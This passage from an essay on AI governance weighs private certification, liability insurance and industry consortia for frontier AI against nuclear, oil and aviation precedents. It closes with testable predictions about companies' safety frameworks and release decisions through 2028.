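A respected private body can also weaken the regulator it depends on. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer plant inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO's success gives politicians a reason to cut the NRC's work, even though INPO insists that it doesn't replace the NRC.

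### Private rules with legal backing

Some researchers want a private body for AI with INPO's expertise and some legal force. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

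Ball would certify whole companies, because models change constantly and a threshold for them soon goes out of date. Private bodies could try different methods, and they could pass safety information between competitors with less antitrust risk than if the competitors talked directly. They could also pay industry salaries, as INPO does, and the oil spill commission credits INPO with avoiding the shortage of expertise that government inspectors often face. Losing the legal protection would be a much stronger penalty than bad publicity.

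The protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes. A developer that expects to lose $50 million a year in misuse lawsuits will pay $10 million for certification, but one that expects to lose only $2 million, because courts rarely hold developers responsible, will not. The scheme therefore attracts companies only where victims would otherwise have a good chance of compensation, and it reduces that chance.

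Competing certifiers may also win customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the government would oversee them, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But to tell a strict certifier from a lax one, officials would need much of the expertise they were supposed to lack. Aviation shows the risk of delegating approval. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised the federal aviation regulator for relying on manufacturers' own engineers to approve technical work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed the crashes partly on excessive delegation to Boeing.

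In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) instead proposes making frontier developers pay for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and requiring them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect them. Victims would still get some compensation, but insurers can't easily price a kind of disaster that has never happened. They would probably need an inspector like INPO to tell them which companies were riskier.

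The models for AI security proposed by RAND, an American research organisation, include an industry consortium that certifies companies and standards that the government enforces. The oil industry's experience shows why it matters who controls such a consortium. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied against safety rules. The lobby group set up its own, and the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* later recommended that the industry make it independent.

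### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If the older codes are a good guide to frontier AI, the following should happen:

- At the end of 2027, at least six of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments will still have no full public safety framework. Eight had none on METR's list.
- In framework revisions published during 2027, more than half of the changes to existing commitments will weaken or remove them, and companies will leave at least a quarter of the changes to their duties unannounced. Zhu's figures were three quarters and 30%.
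- By the end of 2027, no leading company will have published a specific trigger for pausing development that applies whatever its competitors do.
- By the end of 2028, no company will have publicly delayed a major release by a month or more because of a finding by an outside evaluator working inside it.
- If Congress displaces the state frontier laws without imposing binding duties of its own, the leading companies will drop more commitments in the following year than in the year before.

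The prediction about pausing is the most likely to hold, because companies say openly that they won't stop alone. The one about evaluators is the most likely to fail, since Anthropic has already held back a model over its ability to find software flaws, though on its own judgement. A failed prediction wouldn't necessarily be evidence for self-regulation. If Mistral publishes a framework because a regulator demands one, for example, that is an effect of the law. The fairest test is to compare companies bound by a statute with those that have only made promises.
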